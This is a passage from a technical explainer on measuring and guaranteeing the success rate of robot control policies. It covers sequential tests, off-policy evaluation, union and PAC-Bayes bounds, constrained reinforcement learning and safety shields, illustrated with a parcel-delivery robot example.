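Robot trials are slow because a person usually has to reset the scene after each one. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, estimates that measuring one success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real runs, but researchers commonly do 10 to 60. They also tend to ask which of two policies is better, which can take even more data. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) describes a pancake task in which policy A succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and policy B in 11 of 17. Its Bayesian analysis, which initially assumed that every success rate was equally likely, still gave an 11% probability that B was better.

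An evaluator who sees such a result will want to run a few more trials and test again. An ordinary test doesn't allow this, because each extra look at the data is another chance to get a significant result by luck. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, repeated a standard test after each new trial and found that its rate of false positives rose above the stated 5%. Their own test, STEP, allows repeated looks. The evaluator fixes the error rate and the largest number of trials they can run beforehand. For each trial, a program then works out which pairs of success counts justify stopping, spreading the permitted error evenly over all the trials.

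On a towel-folding robot, one version of a policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and a version with more training succeeded in 92%. STEP would have detected the improvement after 19 trials of each. Smaller differences still took many trials to detect. When two policies placed a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials, neither STEP nor the competing tests could separate them. Across the experiments, STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

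Another kind of sequential test resembles a series of bets. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, call theirs N-SCORE. The evaluator starts with an evidence score of X = 1, runs both policies and updates it by

X ← X × (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)),

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies and ξ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. With ξ = 0.5, X grows by half when only the new policy succeeds and halves when only the old one does. If the new policy is no better, X doesn't grow on average, and a theorem known as Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to one in twenty. The evaluator can therefore look after every trial and declare the new policy better as soon as X reaches 20. The size of each bet may depend on past results but not on the one about to arrive.

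The same idea works for a single policy, which is closer to the aim of known reliability. To test whether a success probability exceeds 0.9, the evaluator multiplies X by 1 + ξ(r − 0.9) after each run, where r is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The largest possible bet, ξ = 1/0.9, multiplies X by 1/0.9 after a success and reduces it to zero after a failure. X then reaches 20 after 29 clean runs, so the no-failure rule is this test with the largest bet on every run. With ξ = 0.5, a success multiplies X by 1.05 and a failure by 0.55. The evaluator then needs 62 clean runs, but each failure adds only about a dozen more. RRS would need around 290 runs on average to pass, and the owner could check X after every run.

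A confidence sequence turns such tests into an interval that the evaluator can update after each run. *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026) defines it as a sequence of intervals that all contain the true mean at once with probability at least 1 − δ. An ordinary interval has this guarantee only for one sample size, chosen in advance.

N-SCORE also accepts partial credit, such as the share of subtasks a robot completes. On the simulated task PutContainer, STEP needed 169 trials of each policy counting only successes, while N-SCORE needed 33 with partial credit. Over five simulated tasks, partial credit cut the number of trials by about 70% compared with a fixed batch of 200 per policy. On real robots, it cut the number by about 45% compared with a batch of 50. Both percentages depend on the batch size, and Snyder, Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that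 the choice of 50 was arbitrary.

However, average progress isn't a success rate. A policy that always completes five of six subtasks never succeeds, yet it makes more progress on average than one that finishes the whole job 80% of the time and otherwise does nothing. Even comparing success rates shows only which policy is better. After 225 trials of each policy in a simulated block-stacking task, STEP detected that one with a 3% success rate was better than one that never succeeded. Vincent and colleagues therefore recommend a separate bound for each policy.

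Simulation can replace some real trials, as long as there are enough real ones to correct it. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) recreate each real test scene in a simulator and compare the two outcomes. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated scenes. In 50 further scenes, it succeeds 45 times in simulation and 40 times in reality. The simulator overestimates the success rate by 10 percentage points in these 50 scenes, so the corrected estimate is 80%. The method then calculates a confidence interval that accounts for chance in both sets of runs.

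A poor simulator widens the interval but doesn't invalidate it, provided that the test scenes are independent draws from the real conditions. Badithela and colleagues needed 20–25% fewer real trials in their experiments, a useful but modest reduction. They also describe a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to reduce the number at all.

### Estimating a policy from another policy's runs

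Sometimes nobody can run the new policy before deciding whether to use it. A hospital may have records of past treatments but no permission to try a new rule on patients. Off-policy evaluation estimates the success probability of one policy from runs of a different policy.

The classic method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. If the old policy chose action a in state s with probability b(a|s) and the new one would choose it with probability π(a|s), the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at all its steps:

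w = π(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/b(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_H|s_H)/b(a_H|s_H).

H is the horizon, the number of steps in a run. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel out and the evaluator doesn't need to know them. The average over all runs, counting w for each success and zero for each failure, is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's success probability.

Suppose the parcel robot has been choosing between S and R by a coin toss on each leg, and the owner wants to evaluate RRS. A completed run that followed RRS has a weight of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and every other completed run has a weight of zero, so only about one run in eight is useful. The weighted scores also range from 0 to 8 instead of 0 to 1, which multiplies Hoeffding's deduction by eight. With 600 recorded runs, the deduction is 0.4, so an estimate of 0.94 gives a lower bound of only 0.54.

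With ten legs, one recorded run in 1,024 would match a given route, so more likely than not, none of 600 runs would match. With twenty legs, about one run in a million would match.

The problem also arises when the policies are similar. If the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the new one chooses one of them 60% of the time, the average squared weight grows by 4% per step. After 100 steps it has grown about fiftyfold, so 600 recorded runs provide about as much information as a dozen runs of the new policy.

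An evaluator can avoid these products by estimating a model of the environment from the records and then calculating the new policy's success rate in that model. This works well for the parcel robot, because every recorded shortcut helps to estimate the breakdown risk on shortcuts. But an error in the model can accumulate over the steps. If the estimated breakdown risk is 0.5% per leg and the true risk is 1%, the predicted success rate is 98.5% instead of 97% over three legs, and 61% instead of 37% over 100 legs. A confidence interval calculated as if the model were correct would not account for this error.

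Neither approach can make up for missing data. If the old robot never took the main road, its records contain nothing about the risk there. Theorists measure this gap with a concentrability coefficient, which becomes large when the data rarely include states that the new policy would visit. Steier notes that an infinite coefficient makes reliable improvement impossible without further assumptions, and advises users whose data have poor coverage to collect more before deploying the policy.

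### How a measured rate can mislead

All these calculations assume that trials are independent and that conditions stay constant, and the count of successes can't confirm either. Independence is easy to lose in a laboratory, where, as the robot-learning survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out, trials may share a setup, an operator or one continuous session. In the towel-folding experiment, each policy's 50 trials used five starting positions, ten times each. If the starting position largely determines the outcome, those trials provide little more evidence than five. Five runs without a failure give a lower bound of 0.55 on the success rate, while 50 give 0.94. Conditions can also change during testing, and Vincent and colleagues give the example of lighting that changes as the sun sets.

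Letting the results decide when to stop does more damage, and it can look innocent. Suppose an engineer knows that 29 clean runs are enough for p = 0.9 and restarts the count after each failure. SSS, which fails one time in seven, would produce 29 successes in a row after about 600 runs on average. Every policy that can succeed at all would eventually pass. *AnyRank* (2026), which extends sequential testing to rankings of several policies, identifies this kind of adaptive stopping as a common source of false results. Fixing the number of runs in advance or using a sequential test from the start avoids the problem.

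A flawed success test, like the sensor reading for Osei's cleaning robot, is harder to detect, because the measured rate can be wrong even when the statistics are done correctly. If a policy succeeds 80% of the time and the test also passes half of its failures, the measured rate will settle at 90%, and further runs will only make that wrong figure more precise. The evaluator can look for such errors by checking a random sample of the passes by hand. In this example, about one pass in nine would be a failure.

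The most serious limit is that a bound applies only to the conditions of the trials. Vincent and colleagues tested a robot trained to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. When none of the other objects on the table were red, it succeeded in 38 of 50 runs, for a lower bound of 0.641 at 95% confidence. When they put another red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50 and the bound fell to 0.035. They had expected the red object to reduce the robot's success, but such effects aren't always easy to predict. In their simulations, changing the colour of the object the robot handled hurt performance in some tasks but not in others, for no clear reason.

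Snyder, Hancock and colleagues found a similar drop with a robot that cleans up spills. It succeeded in 80% of trials with a white towel and a short blue mug, and in 28% with a checkered towel and a tall cyan one. *Physical AI* warns that small software changes, such as using a different control rate or giving the policy a different amount of past observation, also alter the system under test.

Schnitzer and colleagues' method covers variation between tasks, but only if the next task comes from the same population as the sampled ones. They leave the move from simulation to reality for future work. A user who knows how far conditions may change can allow for it. If at least 95% of real runs will take place under the trial conditions, a policy with a measured lower bound of 0.93 will succeed at least 0.95 × 0.93 = 88% of the time, even if it fails in all the other runs. But the user has to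 get the 95% from knowledge of where the policy will be used, because the trial runs don't show how often conditions there will match the trial conditions.

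## What a smaller set of candidate policies gains and costs

Trial runs measure a policy after training has produced it. The constraints, specifications and demonstrations that Wen recommends act earlier, each removing some of the policies that training could return. For the parcel robot, it is only partly true that the remaining policies are more reliable.

### Three filters on 27 plans

Closing the yard cuts the robot's 27 plans to eight, and the 8-minute deadline then removes RRR. Suppose the owner has watched an experienced driver take the main road on the first leg, and requires the robot to do the same. That leaves RSS, RSR and RRS. Each row of the table adds a filter to those in the rows above.

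| Filter | Plans left | Plans that reach 0.9 | Lowest success probability | Highest success probability | Plan with the highest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 22 | 0 | 0.997 | CCC (succeeds 0.997) |
| Yard closed | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0.941 | SSS (succeeds 0.857) |
| Deadline | 7 | 3 | 0.857 | 0.941 | SSS (succeeds 0.857) |
| Main road first | 3 | 2 | 0.898 | 0.941 | RSS (succeeds 0.898) |

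The first filter makes the robot less reliable because it rules out the yard, which is the safest route. Without the yard, only 3 of 8 plans reach a success probability of 0.9, compared with 22 of 27 before. The owner has to close the yard anyway, for reasons unrelated to breakdowns. The other two filters remove bad plans, which raises the lowest success probability from 0 to 0.898.

Even so, the robot can fail to meet a required success rate of 0.9. If training maximises return over the three remaining plans, it picks RSS, which falls just short. The demonstration has also ruled out SRR, which succeeds 94% of the time. The owner therefore has to check each plan against the success requirement. Doing so eliminates RSS and leaves RSR and RRS, which are equally good.

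If the requirement were 0.89, all three plans would meet it, and the owner wouldn't need to know which one training would choose. Narrowing can make a proof easier in this way, because a bound that holds for every remaining candidate also holds for the one training returns. But the owner needs to know the breakdown risks to calculate such a bound.

### Choosing among policies on the same runs

A learner with only sampling access has to estimate success probabilities from runs, and with more candidates, an unreliable policy is more likely to pass by chance. Suppose an engineer wants a policy that succeeds at least 99% of the time. No permitted plan for the parcel robot does, so this example uses another robot, with 27 candidate policies. For a single policy, the no-failure rule requires 299 clean runs at 95% confidence. Suppose the engineer runs each policy 299 times, and all 27 fall just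 short of 0.99. Each has about a 5% chance of a clean record. If the records are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one policy has a clean record and the engineer releases it.

The union bound corrects for this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. If each of K substandard policies can pass with probability at most δ/K, the probability that any of them passes is at most K × δ/K = δ. This is true even if the records are related, for example because all the policies faced the same simulated scenes. Putting δ/K in place of δ in the no-failure rule gives

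n ≥ ln(K/δ) / ln(1/p).

To certify a reliability of 0.99 at 95% joint confidence, the engineer needs 408 runs without a failure per policy for K = 3 candidates and 627 for K = 27. A million candidates would need only 1,673 runs each. The total number of runs grows much faster, from 1,224 for three policies to 16,929 for 27.

Choosing a policy first and then testing only that one on fresh runs usually takes fewer runs. The textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) explains why this works. A rule's average score on a sample is an unbiased estimate of its true performance if the rule was fixed independently of the sample, but not if someone picked the rule because it scored well there. Fresh runs are independent of the choice because they weren't used to make it. The final test then takes 299 clean runs whether the engineer started with three policies or a billion. With 50 runs per policy to choose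 among the 27, the total is 1,649 runs. In *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, Langford (2005) urged researchers to report their classifiers' results with this kind of bound from a separate test set.

Narrowing therefore doesn't make the final test cheaper. It does reduce the number of runs needed to choose a policy, and it can make the chosen one more likely to pass if the filters mostly remove bad policies. It also makes the search easier. According to Steier, finding a near-optimal policy in a small, finite MDP takes a number of episodes roughly proportional to

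S × A × H³ / ε²,

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps and ε the permitted shortfall. Removing one action out of three cuts this by a third. Mason's flag-collecting robot probably benefited in this way when it followed one of the pre-selected plans.

In the union bound, K has to include every policy the engineer could have chosen on the basis of the runs. An engineer who runs 27 policies, drops 24 because they failed and then sets K = 3 for the same data gets an invalid bound. A filter reduces K only if it is based on something other than those runs, such as a rule about the yard or an earlier demonstration. Policies that drop out before the test runs begin don't count toward K. If training searches an infinite space and produces ten networks, which the engineer then compares on new runs, K is 10 and each network needs 528 clean runs.

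### Preferring some policies without banning the rest

The engineer can divide δ unequally. Suppose three of the 27 policies resemble the demonstrations and the engineer trusts them more. Before any runs, the engineer gives each of the three a weight of 0.3 and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other 24. A policy with weight w is then allowed a probability of at most wδ of passing wrongly. Since the weights add up to 1, the probability that any policy passes wrongly is still at most δ. Each trusted policy needs 418 clean runs, only ten more than if the other 24 had been excluded. Each of the others needs 844, but they remain available in case the engineer trusted the wrong policies. *Machine Learning* calls this approach Occam's razor.

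Equal division is impossible for a neural network, which has infinitely many possible settings. With such a large set, training may find a policy that fits only its training cases. The textbook's example is predicting from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or odd date. If every possible rule is allowed and the sample covers at most half the students, some rule will be right about every student in the sample. Its predictions for the other students will be no better than chance, so on average it will be wrong about at least a quarter of all students.

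PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea of weights to infinite sets. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied them to robots that have to work in unfamiliar environments. The designer first chooses a probability distribution P₀ over policies, called the prior. Training on N randomly sampled environments then produces a new distribution P, and the robot draws its policy at random from P. With probability at least 1 − δ,

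failure rate in new environments ≤ failure rate in the N environments + √( [ KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ) ] / 2N ).

KL(P‖P₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved P away from the prior. It is the average of ln(P/P₀) over policies drawn from P. If the prior gives K policies equal weight and training settles on one of them, the divergence is ln K, the same term as in the union bound. Training minimises the whole right-hand side, so it moves P away from the prior only when the improvement on the sampled environments outweighs the increase in the penalty. The bound still holds if the prior is a bad choice, but it is weaker.

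### What a wider search did to a robot's guarantee

Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle that uses a depth sensor to steer among 20 to 40 cylinders. They began with 50 steering rules and a uniform prior. After training on 100 random obstacle courses, the bound gave a success rate of at least 82.2% at 99% confidence. They ran the vehicle on 100,000 further courses and estimated its true success rate at 91.3%. With 10,000 training courses, the bound rose to 90.4%, close to the true rate of 91.7%.

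Next they let ten steering parameters vary freely, again with 100 courses. The true success rate rose slightly to 92.5%, but the guaranteed rate fell to 77.6%. The larger set of policies may not explain the whole drop, because this experiment also used a different prior.

A separate test would have given at least as good a bound here. If the first vehicle succeeded on 91 of 100 fresh courses, the Clopper–Pearson bound at 99% confidence would be about 82%, the same as the PAC-Bayes bound. For the second vehicle, 92 successes would give about 83%, clearly better than the PAC-Bayes bound of 77.6%. Each simulation took about a hundredth of a second, so testing on fresh courses would have taken very little time. PAC-Bayes bounds are more useful when environments are scarce and the designer needs all of them for training.

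Keeping the policy near the prior may also improve it. In a second experiment, Majumdar and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to grasp 2,000 different objects. The guaranteed success rate was 70.6%, and the arm picked up 82% of 1,000 new objects. An identical network trained without the penalty for moving away from the prior picked up 78%. The difference suggests that staying near the prior reduced overfitting, although it comes from a comparison of only two networks.

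The bound covers the average over policies drawn from P, so a single policy may do much worse than the bound suggests, as with Yang's averages over seeds. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that safety-critical uses may call for a single fixed policy and leave this to future work. Until then, a user who wants a fixed policy should test it separately.

The bound also assumes that new environments come from the same population as the training ones. A small drone trained in 1,000 simulated courses had a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, and it completed 18 of 20 real flights. That is consistent with the guarantee but doesn't confirm it, since 18 successes in 20 give a lower bound of only 72% at 95% confidence. If the designer can limit how much the population will change, a modified bound allows for the change but is looser. In an example with larger obstacles than in training, 5,000 training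 courses gave a guaranteed success rate of 80.3%, while the true rate was about 91.8%.

### PAC-Bayes bounds on other quantities

According to the review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), robotics researchers increasingly use PAC-Bayes bounds both to certify policies and to train them. Users need to check which quantity a bound covers. *PAC-DP* (Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train diffusion policies, which generate actions by removing noise from random numbers step by step. The bound covers the error in predicting that noise. The trained policies had higher measured success rates than ordinary diffusion policies, but the bound doesn't cover those rates.

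*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) certifies expected discounted return, which may leave the success rate unknown, as in the parcel robot example. Its bound accounts for the dependence between successive steps in a run. Earlier bounds were practically useless because the data they required grew with 1/(1 − γ)⁴, a factor of 100 million at γ = 0.99. The new bound's data requirement grows with 1/(1 − γ), a factor of 100. However, the bound also depends on the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before the agent's starting point stops mattering. Zitouni and colleagues estimate the mixing time from the data and warn that too low an estimate makes the bound overconfident. They therefore use deliberately high estimates, which loosen the bound but keep it valid.

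### When the filters are wrong

The parcel robot's owner loses little by excluding SRR, because RRS and RSR are just as good. But suppose roadworks raise the breakdown risk on the first stretch of main road to 10%. RRS and RSR then succeed only 85% of the time. SRR still succeeds 94% of the time and is the only plan avoiding the yard that reaches 90%, but it was excluded because of the demonstration. A final test would probably reject whichever of the three remaining plans the owner tried, which protects the parcels. The owner might still wrongly conclude that the job can't be done reliably, when the problem is that the driver's habit is out of date.

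Filters can also conflict even when any two of them are compatible. Suppose the owner shortens the deadline to 6 minutes. CCC meets the new deadline and the 0.9 requirement, SSS meets the deadline and avoids the yard, and RRS avoids the yard and reaches 0.9. No plan meets all three requirements. If the filters are strict, no plan is left, so the owner learns that the requirements conflict. If training instead treats the filters as penalties to weigh against one another, it will return a compromise without any sign of the conflict. Wen points out that, without first solving the learning problem, it is hard to tell how to weight competing objectives or how a policy trained with given weights will perform.

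Demonstrations can narrow the search too far in a less visible way. Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, use them to train a network whose behaviour depends on a short list of numbers, z. For a robot that picks up mugs, different values of z lead to different grips along the rim. The researchers then fix the network and adjust only the distribution of z, using new environments and a PAC-Bayes bound. The demonstrations therefore supply the prior, and Ren and colleagues report much stronger guarantees than earlier work with simpler priors. But the robot can never learn a grip that no value of z produces. Ren and colleagues warn that the copied policies can fail if the demonstrations were unsafe or don't suit new environments. Adjusting the distribution of z can correct this only if some value of z gives a better policy.

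A mistaken restriction does more harm when the guarantee relies on it. Steier gives the example of bounds for MDPs whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. An engineer who applies such a bound to arbitrary features taken from a neural network may get a figure that looks certain but means nothing. New runs of the finished policy don't depend on that assumption, so they can expose the error unless the success test contains the same one. For example, if the owner marks the yard in the wrong place on the map and uses the same map to judge the runs, the robot can cross the real yard on every delivery and still pass.

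## Ruling out policies with constraints

The parcel robot's owner could close the yard to the robot by crossing 19 plans off a list of 27. Nobody can list all the policies a neural network might represent, so designers need another way to rule out the unacceptable ones. They usually assign unwanted events a cost, separate from the reward, and limit how much cost the policy may incur.

### Rewards with a budget for costs

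A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more cost functions added. A cost function assigns a number c to every step, just as a reward does, and J_C(π) is the expected total cost under policy π. The problem is then to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the limit. To close the yard, the owner sets c to 1 for each crossing and d to 0. The policies that respect every limit form the feasible set, and training should return the one with the highest expected reward. If the MDP is small and all its probabilities are known, linear programming can find that policy, as Achiam, Held and colleagues note in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). A learner with only sampling access has to estimate both the reward and the cost from runs.

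The limit applies to the average over all runs, and very different policies can have the same average. Suppose one robot scrapes a wall in one run out of ten, at a cost of 1, and another hits a forklift in one run out of a hundred, at a cost of 10. Both have an average cost of 0.1. To tell them apart, a designer has to limit the probability of a violation or the cost of each run.

| Limit | Scrapes a wall | Hits a forklift |
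|---|---|---|
| Average cost of at most 0.1 | Met | Met |
| At most 5% of runs with any cost | Broken | Met |
| No run with a cost above 5 | Met | Broken |

If costs are never negative, their average still limits how often high costs can occur. By Markov's inequality, the share of runs with a cost of x or more is at most the average divided by x. With an average of 0.1, at most 10% of runs can have a cost of 1 or more, and at most 1% can have a cost of 10 or more. The two robots are exactly at these limits.

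The simplest cost for constraining reliability is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. The expected cost is then the probability of failure, so a limit of 0.1 requires a success probability of at least 0.9. As with a reward for success, the expected cost equals this probability only without discounting.

### Meeting the limit by tossing a coin

Suppose the yard is closed and the parcel robot's owner requires the robot to succeed at least 90% of the time on average. The best fixed plan that meets this constraint is RRS, which succeeds 94.1% of the time and has a return of 2.41.

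A randomised policy can earn more. If the robot runs RRS with probability q and SSS otherwise, it needs

0.941q + 0.857(1 − q) = 0.9,

which gives q ≈ 0.51. The return is then about 3.95, well above that of RRS alone. This is a general feature of CMDPs. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, while a CMDP may not.

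If the robot tosses the coin before each delivery, every robot succeeds 90% of the time in the long run. If the manufacturer tosses it once per robot, the fleet still averages 90%, but nearly half the robots succeed only 85.7% of the time for as long as they are in service. Both arrangements satisfy the constraint because the expectation averages over the coin toss. A customer who buys one robot and needs 90% from it therefore needs a constraint that applies to each robot. That rules out SSS and leaves a return of 2.41.

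### A penalty that adjusts itself

Many deep-learning methods for CMDPs turn the limit into a penalty whose size changes during training. They combine the reward and the cost in one function, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ( J_C(π) − d ).

The number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is never negative. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as a learned price of violating the constraint. Training alternates between two updates:

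1. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO improves the policy for the reward r − λc, while λ stays fixed.
2. The program estimates the policy's cost from recent runs and changes λ to max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d)), where α sets the size of the change.

The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it.

The parcel robot shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the failure rate is limited to 10% and each policy update finds the best plan for the current λ. At λ = 0 the best plan is SSS, which fails 14.3% of the time, so λ rises. Once λ passes 38.1, RRS scores higher. RRS fails only 5.9% of the time, so λ falls back below 38.1 and SSS becomes the best plan again. Training alternates between the two indefinitely. In the long run about 51% of the updates choose RRS, the same share as in the best mixture, but an owner who stops training gets only one of the plans, and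 nearly half the time it will be SSS.

A neural network changes more gradually and may settle on a mixture, but it often oscillates too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, trace the oscillation to the multiplier update, which adds up all past violations and is what engineers call an integral controller. It reacts late because a total built up over many updates takes many more to come down. An earlier remedy, the PID method, adds one term for the current violation and another for how fast it is changing, but its settings need careful tuning. Zhang and colleagues also estimate disturbances from noise and from the changing policy, and correct for them. They start with a limit near the policy's initial cost and tighten it gradually to d.

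They compared the three rules on simulated robots, combining each with PPO. On the task CarPush, training with the plain multiplier violated the limit 68% of the time. PID reduced this to 62% and the new rule to 42%. On RacecarGoal the figures were 81%, 72% and 47%. The new rule is a large improvement, but it still violated the limit for almost half of training. Some of that is deliberate, since the gradual tightening permits early violations, so the method is only suitable for training a real robot if those violations can be tolerated.

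Users of the finished policy care more about violations after training. On Swimmer, another simulated robot, final policies trained with PID violated the limit 28% of the time with one learning algorithm and 38% with another. With the new rule, the rates were 14% and 12%. A policy trained with a constraint may therefore still break it, and the multiplier method gives no confidence level for how often.

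A designer may also want a separate limit for each state, because a single multiplier gives violations the same weight in a risky doorway as in a safe corridor. A second network can supply a multiplier for every state, but this makes the oscillation worse, according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). That paper adds a quadratic penalty that takes effect as soon as a violation occurs.

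### Small steps with a bound on the violation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, aims to keep the policy within the limit at every update, not only at the end. It uses runs of the current policy to estimate how a small change would affect reward and cost. It then chooses the change with the greatest estimated gain in reward that keeps the estimated cost within d and the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies to at most a small number η.

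The second condition is needed because the estimates are reliable only near the current policy. If an update solves this problem exactly, the new policy π′ satisfies

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2η) γm / (1 − γ)².

Here m is the most that the new policy's choices change the expected future cost in any state, compared with the old policy's choices. When the new choices barely change this cost, m is close to zero, and so is the possible violation.

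The bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, the permitted excess is 1,400m. If a step can cost at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound rules nothing out once m is above about 0.07. The bound also covers only the expected cost, and only for an exact solution. The working algorithm uses approximations and sampled data, and it sometimes exceeds the cost limit. If no nearby policy appears to meet the limit, the algorithm updates the policy only to reduce cost. Achiam and colleagues also build in a margin by adding a predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon to the cost.

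CPO was tested on simulated robots that had to run in a circle wider than the permitted area, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. It brought the cost almost directly to the limit in every experiment, while the multiplier method often over- or under-corrected. With that method, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, around the 350th update, and then its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Fixed penalties did worse. For the same robot, a penalty weight of 1 led to huge costs, and a weight of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn any reward.

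Keeping the failure rate right at the limit maximises reward, but the finished policy will then probably fail the user's test. Suppose the user requires a 90% success rate at 95% confidence, and training produces a policy that succeeds exactly 90% of the time. A valid test passes that policy at most about 5% of the time. The training limit should therefore be stricter than the requirement. In the earlier 600-run test, a policy with a true success rate of 94% passed about 98% of the time, so limiting the failure rate to 6% would be sensible where the environment allows it.

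### Describing a task with constraints

Researchers first used constraints mostly for safety. Roy and colleagues proposed them as a general way to tell an agent how to behave. They required a video game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, avoiding lava 99% of the time, and having energy left 99% of the time.

The researchers first tried to enforce the requirements with penalties in the reward, testing seven weights for each requirement. With two requirements, 2 of the 49 combinations produced a policy that met both and navigated well. With all three, none of the 343 combinations did. They then replaced the weights with costs of 0 or 1 per step, let the multipliers adjust, and set each limit to the desired frequency. A designer can choose such a limit directly, without guessing what a typical cost might be.

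However, these frequencies are measured over steps, not runs. A policy that avoids lava on 99% of steps may still touch it once in every 100-step run.

The experiments also showed that a policy may be able to satisfy every constraint without doing anything useful. With five requirements at once, the character learned to satisfy them but failed at navigation. Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, found similar results in Safety Gym, where simulated robots move among hazards. In the Car-Goal2 task, ordinary training with a multiplier reduced violations to 5% and return to 2% of an unconstrained agent's. But in Point-Push2, a version that gave the agent extra information about its distance from a hazard kept 94% of the return with 17% of the violations.

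Roy and colleagues solved the problem by making success a constraint too. When they required the character to reach its goal in 99% of episodes, it learned to navigate and to meet the other requirements. It learned faster when the multiplier for success could also increase the weight of the ordinary reward, which guides the character towards the goal. The objection is therefore easy to answer for known reliability, because a policy that does nothing never succeeds and so violates the main constraint. But the 99% was a training target, and the evaluations during training used ten episodes at a time, too few to confirm such a high rate.

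Some sets of constraints have no solution, and the multiplier method doesn't detect this. When Roy and colleagues required their character never to touch the ground, the multiplier kept growing until learning collapsed. They prevented the collapse by rescaling the multipliers so that they and the reward's weight always add up to 1. Training then stays stable even if no policy can satisfy the constraints, so a designer should watch for constraints that stay violated.

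In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) went further and set the reward to zero. In Wen's example, a zero reward made every policy optimal, including useless ones. Here, a policy is acceptable if and only if it meets the constraints. The multipliers replace the weights a designer would otherwise have to tune by hand.

The researchers, from Sony, applied this to a six-legged robot on wheels that had to stand up from different starting poses. They wrote five kinds of constraint:

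- At the end, each hip angle must be within 0.001 radians of its target, and each knee position within a millimetre.
- The robot must not fall over.
- Its body must not touch the floor.
- No hip joint may turn faster than 2 radians per second.
- The body must finish almost parallel to the floor.

The pose constraint applies only at the final step, so the robot can move in any way before then. In simulation, a policy trained with only the first two kinds of constraint stood up, while policies trained on five hand-written rewards didn't. Ishihara and colleagues don't claim that every reward would fail. The algorithm also mattered, since two existing methods failed to learn the same constraints.

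The policy trained with all five kinds of constraint stood up on the real robot from all 19 poses tested, without further training. The team chose the poses, and made nine deliberately difficult, so the result doesn't strictly support the lower bound of 0.85 on the success rate that a random sample would. In simulation, the robot's body still touched the floor 0.6% of the time, although the limit was zero. Adding the limit on joint speed had raised this figure from 0.1% to 1%, which suggests that meeting one constraint can make another harder to meet, even when all are reasonable. The method suits only tasks with a clear standard of "good enough", so it can't express an instruction such as walking as fast as possible.

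### Blocking actions before they do harm

A penalty is too weak to enforce a ban that must hold on every run, including the first run of training. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, proposed a shield, a separate program that prevents the agent from taking unsafe actions. The shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions at each step or let the agent choose and replace only unsafe choices.

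A shield must block actions that could make a later violation unavoidable. For example, a car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge, because at some point no action can save it. The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic and supplies a simplified model of what each action might lead to. A program starts with all the states that satisfy the rule and removes any state in which every action could lead outside the set. It repeats this until nothing changes, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to stay within the remaining states.

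Suppose the parcel robot must finish within 6 planned minutes and has taken the main road on the first leg. Taking it again on the second would use up all 6 minutes and leave no time for the third. The shield therefore blocks the main road on the second leg, even though taking it wouldn't make the robot late yet.

The model doesn't need exact probabilities, but it must include everything that can really happen. If it does, the rule holds throughout training and afterwards, however badly the agent learns. That is a much stronger guarantee than CPO or a multiplier can give. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the difference in a small grid world with lava. An unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training, while shielded agents had only a few violations. (They had some because those shields tolerated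 a small risk.)

A constraint can rule out good policies as well as bad ones. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, considers a wheeled robot that tends to malfunction after two right turns in a row. A rule against turning right at a certain spot would stop the robot from learning what lies that way. A rule against two consecutive right turns lets it turn right there if it didn't just make a right turn, so it may still find the policy that would be best without the rule. Chen gives a way to check before training whether a constraint keeps the best policy available, but only for deterministic, fully known environments.

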